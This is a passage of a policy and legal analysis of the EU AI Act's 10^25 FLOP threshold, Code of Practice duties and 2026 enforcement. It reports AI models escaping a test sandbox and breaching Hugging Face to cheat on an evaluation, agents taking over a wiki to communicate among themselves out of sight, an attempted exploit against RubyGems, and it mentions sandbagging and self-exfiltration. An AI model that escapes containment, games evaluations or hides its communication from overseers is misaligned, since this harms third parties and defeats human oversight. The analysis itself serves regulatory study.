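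Erben and colleagues concede that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened as developers put more effort into later stages of training. They also concede that compute does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks, which is a serious limitation when the concern is a single dangerous task, such as helping to design a pathogen. They acknowledge that any definition of cumulative compute gives developers a reason to design around it, and that researchers still do not understand well how capabilities relate to systemic risk.

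External checks on providers' compute claims are possible but not common practice. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three civil society organisations and several supporters complained in a November 2026 open letter that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a hardware-based estimate with one based on the number of parameters, investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, and protecting whistleblowers. Cloud companies could also confirm how much computing a customer used, but it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the regulator demand their data.

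### Objections to the threshold

The law defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, but the 10^25 FLOP threshold is a fixed number from 2023. As the leading models improve, the presumption covers more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the following months.

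One reply is that providers can contest the classification. The European Commission does not treat "high-impact" as a fixed level of capability and expects the bar to rise, so an argument that would have failed in 2024 may succeed now. But each challenge corrects the classification of only one model, at the provider's expense, and the duties apply in the meantime. The Commission must also update the threshold by delegated act, which requires no new legislation, when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

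Algorithmic progress creates the opposite problem, because it lowers the compute needed for a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 would take 1/216 as much three years later, or about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the 10^23 test for general-purpose models. The rate is an average and may not hold for every capability, but even a much slower rate would soon put 2023's most advanced capabilities well below the 10^25 threshold.

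Erben and colleagues reply that the threshold should identify the leading models, whatever they can do, and that developers have tended to spend efficiency gains on larger models. Society may also adapt to a capability that was once dangerous, for example by using AI for defence. This argument fits the Act's relative definition, but it is less convincing for risks that do not depend on the model being at the frontier, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is still just as useful for that when better models exist.

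Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses when it runs. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or tries several answers and picks the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that with enough computation in use, a model might need only 10^24 FLOP of training to reach a capability that would otherwise need 10^26. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a model could stay below the threshold and still be very capable. Ansari still considers training thresholds a useful pre-screen, but wants further rules for deployment. Post-training counts towards the threshold, so the threshold does capture some of the preparation for this kind of reasoning. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training.

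In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examined a family of specialised models that design proteins. A user can specify part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and ESM3 fills in the rest. They judged that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, including design and weaponisation. This was a qualitative judgement, made without experiments, and they acknowledge that other researchers doubt such tools add much real-world risk. Anyone can download the smallest version, but the larger ones are available only through an API with safety filters.

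The Commission could in theory designate ESM3, and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output to consider. But only a general-purpose model can be a model with systemic risk, and ESM3 does not generate human language or images. Lowering the 10^25 threshold would not remove this obstacle. Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission read "general-purpose" more broadly, designate the model, and then revise its guidelines to match. They also discuss amending the Act so that a model can pose systemic risk without being general-purpose, and using other laws such as export controls.

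Their case is weaker for the downloadable version than they suggest. They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about ten times the threshold for general-purpose models. But with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens, the standard formula gives 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11), or about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The developer would have had to train on the data about 165 times to reach the higher figure. That figure probably belongs to the largest version. If so, the downloadable version, which worries them most, fails the compute part of the test as well as the language part.

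### Whether to raise the threshold

Most of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. In February 2026 the review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises press coverage of an internal note. By April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one. The threshold is unchanged in the July text of the Act.

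Erben and colleagues proposed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP because they thought 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The regulator's capacity supports their argument, because the AI Office's evaluation unit was too small to examine tens of models in depth. It had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

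More recent evidence counts against 10^26. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. A threshold at that level would have missed those frontier models, which have high-impact capabilities by definition. Anthropic gave only an upper bound, so its disclosure does not show whether a smaller increase, such as to 3 × 10^25, would also have missed them. Erben and colleagues also suggested setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, but this could miss frontier models too if one developer trains a far larger model than its rivals.

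Models that fell below a higher threshold would not lose their legal status, because Article 51 depends on capabilities and compute only creates a presumption. But the European Commission currently treats crossing the compute threshold, or making a large enough modification to a model with high-impact capabilities, as the only triggers for notification. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the Commission would have to find the frontier models below it and designate them one by one, which would use some of the capacity that the higher threshold was supposed to save.

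A better option would be to combine a higher threshold with a test of capabilities. Older models would then no longer be classed as posing systemic risk, but the Commission could still identify efficient new ones. Article 51(3) already lets the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators by delegated act, and another Joint Research Centre study proposes a method for identifying high-impact capabilities. However, the internal note lists the criteria for systemic risk among the work that the Commission has given lower priority.

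## Extra duties for systemic-risk models, and enforcement

Once a model counts as posing systemic risk, Article 55 also requires its provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run and to include everything the same provider does to it afterwards. The duties therefore start well before release and continue while the model is on the market.

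Article 55 does not specify how providers must meet its obligations. The Code's safety and security chapter sets out ten commitments for doing so, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and most other leading Western developers have signed.

### Evaluating the model and deciding whether to release it

Evaluations must follow standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art and must include adversarial testing. Under the Code, testers try to bring out the model's full capabilities, with the tools and effort a realistic attacker would use, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. They also have to allow for models that deliberately underperform during testing.

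The duty to assess and reduce risks covers a model's development as well as its release and use. A signatory first writes a framework explaining how it will judge and manage these risks. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release, then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The developer of the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model would probably write its framework while the model was still in training. During training, it would also run lighter evaluations at points fixed in advance, such as after a certain amount of compute.

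Every signatory must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

It must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights.

For each of the four risks, the provider defines tiers based on what the model can do and decides which tiers are acceptable. For cyberattacks, a model in a low tier might be able to find known flaws in small programs, and one in a high tier might be able to break into a well-defended network without help. The provider must leave a safety margin because tests can miss things. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must reduce it before going ahead, which can mean delaying or restricting the release.

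Each provider sets these tiers itself, which is the weakest part of the scheme. Two companies could find the same capability in their models, reach opposite decisions about release, and both comply with the Code.

By the time it releases the model, the provider must send the AI Office a report that describes the evaluations and safeguards and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The report can be up to 15 business days late if the provider has sent an interim version and the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith. For its most capable models, the provider must update the report at least every six months. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so a provider can release a model before anyone there has read the report.

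Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and publicly and found nobody qualified. The second exception could become common if qualified evaluators remain scarce.

Commitment 8, on who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk, is an example of how much interpretation the Code needs. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, examines its three measures: define responsibilities, provide resources and promote a healthy risk culture. The study concentrates on the first, which it finds most in need of clarification. That measure distinguishes four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In a typical company, the head of product might own the risk of cyberattacks,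 a risk officer who isn't responsible for shipping products would monitor how the head of product handles it, internal auditors would check both, and a board committee would oversee the whole arrangement.

The study interprets the commitment as a lawyer would a statute, by its wording, context and purpose. It then compares that interpretation with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns it into a checklist. The checklist gives signatories to the voluntary code a good idea of what the AI Office might look for.

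### Reporting incidents and securing the model

Providers must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. The Act gives no number of days. The Code does:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's parameters | 5 days |
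| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The reporting period begins when the provider knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in the incident. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

It is less clear what counts as a serious incident. The Act's general definition was written for AI systems and covers harm to people, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property and the environment. The Code adds a separate category for cyberattacks. If a model breaks into a company's servers but causes little damage, the incident could therefore be reportable under the Code but arguably not under the Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the best-known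 incident so far, OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

The cybersecurity duty covers the model and its physical infrastructure. A signatory to the Code sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. The Code treats a model that tries to copy itself to outside systems as a kind of insider threat, and suggests using sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running software. It exempts models less capable than one anybody can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing them.

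### The Commission's powers

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | To check compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access through an API or to the source code, and appoint outside experts to help | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |
| 93 | Require the provider to comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When necessary and appropriate; for risk-reduction measures, only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern |
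| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | For intentional or negligent breaches |

The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million. One with a turnover of €100 million can be fined up to €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover.

The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules, obstructing an investigation or ignoring a measure under Article 93. Obstruction includes giving false, incomplete or misleading answers to an information request and refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A provider can sometimes avoid an Article 93 measure by offering commitments during talks with the Commission, which can then make them binding.

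A simple majority of the Scientific Panel's members can issue an alert that lets the Commission request information, evaluate a model or request measures, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

The effect of a recall would depend on how the model was released. If the provider runs the model on its own servers, it can switch off access in the EU. If it has published the parameters, it can take down the official download but cannot retrieve the copies people already have.

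### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published two days later, is consistent with that date. It reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

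The Commission's requests covered two areas. On safety and security, it asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. It sent the requests on copyright and transparency to more than 30 companies that had either not published a training summary or not answered informal questions about copyright.

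Virkkunen named no recipients. She told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but that others had not because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Cornelißen reported that in September the Commission still would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. Both had received requests by the end of October. The AI Office had found that the documents they provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

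The October requests followed incidents during testing in which two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The Commission later asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

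A formal request adds little if a provider is already cooperating fully. It matters when the provider is not, because the Commission can fine providers for misleading answers to formal requests but not for misleading answers in informal conversations.

### OpenAI's incidents and what it reported

Three OpenAI incidents became public between July and September 2026.

In the Hugging Face incident, the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then broke into the company's live systems. Stan reports they did this to cheat on their evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and the following week, on 21 July, OpenAI said its pre-release models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office.

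In May, before that breach, thousands of OpenAI agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. They used it for weeks to communicate with each other and left about 18,000 messages, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), an AFP report. OpenAI publicly confirmed this on 5 September, weeks after its leadership had learned of it, according to press reports that Cornelißen cites.

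On 11 September, outside security researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to get public information, and that it could not confirm the rest.

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) and ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), both based on news agency reports, included this statement in stories about the wiki. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that OpenAI had notified the Commission of only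 the Hugging Face breach, not the wiki or RubyGems incidents. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this for RubyGems.

Regnier may have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face. He declined to give the date the report arrived, which would have helped settle the question. Euractiv's account seems somewhat more likely to be right because it is later and more specific.

If OpenAI did not report the wiki incident, whether it broke the rules depends mostly on whether the incident counts as serious. If it was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had five days to report it after learning that its agents were involved, so a delay of several weeks would be far too long. Such a delay would probably also miss the 15-day limit for serious harm to property. But if agents filling a small public wiki with messages is a nuisance rather than a serious incident, OpenAI had no duty to report it.

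The same problem arises with RubyGems. A week after the researchers published their findings, OpenAI had still not filed a report. OpenAI said it could not confirm an attempted exploit, but this is a weak defence because the Code requires only a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved. A better defence would be that the attempt did no serious harm. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, and notes that the company announced a new internal system for faster incident reporting the same week.

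The Commission responded with a public warning on 11 September, when Regnier said it was high time for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to publicly raise a recall over specific incidents. Article 93 requires the Commission to evaluate a model before it can require risk-reduction measures, but not before a recall, though a recall must still be necessary and appropriate.

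### Whether the Act covers testing

OpenAI and Anthropic have a stronger possible defence for the summer's incidents in Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry. He thinks the Act clearly does not cover testing, and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests.

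An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said the Hugging Face breach did affect the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The text does not clearly support this intuitive comparison. Article 2(8) makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as planned testing outside a laboratory or simulation, which is unlikely to cover an escape.

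The Commission has better arguments for applying the Act before release. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, which would mean little if the Act never applied before release. It also requires adversarial testing, and the Hugging Face breach happened during a cybersecurity evaluation. It would make little sense for a provider to owe the regulator a careful evaluation but have no duties to it when the evaluation causes harm. The Commission could also argue that some tests involve new versions of a model already on the market, which its guidelines treat as the same model. That would depend on how OpenAI and Anthropic developed the models involved.

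These arguments would support a broader claim than the official made. If the duties begin with pre-training, a provider that tests a dangerous model in a badly secured environment may be in breach even if nothing escapes. The Commission seems reluctant to adopt that reading, perhaps because it would then have to supervise work inside laboratories every day. The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide the question.

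### Pace and capacity

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had announced no formal proceedings, orders or fines under Chapter V. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies.

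The civil society groups whose open letter called for independent checks on compute also want the Commission to move faster and follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. This is difficult because the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July.

The Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts in June (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), and the AI Office has since gained a lead scientific adviser for model testing. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. The testing was probably not a formal evaluation under Article 92, since in December the Commission still described its dealings with the two companies as requests for information only.

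The Commission has good reasons to move in stages. It has to show that restricting a model is necessary, and a company can challenge a fine in court. Informal contact also saves staff time when a provider cooperates. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative, although he represents providers and so has reason to welcome that. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream providers, which could bring it information that model providers leave out.

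This approach works better for missing paperwork than for incidents. A training summary that arrives three months late is still useful, but a model that escaped in July may have several successors by the time an investigation opens in January. The delay matters more because the Commission cannot rely on companies to report incidents. Hugging Face disclosed its breach before OpenAI acknowledged its role, and outside researchers uncovered the activity on RubyGems. According to Bot Mutiny, the Scientific Panel's experts warned Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported.
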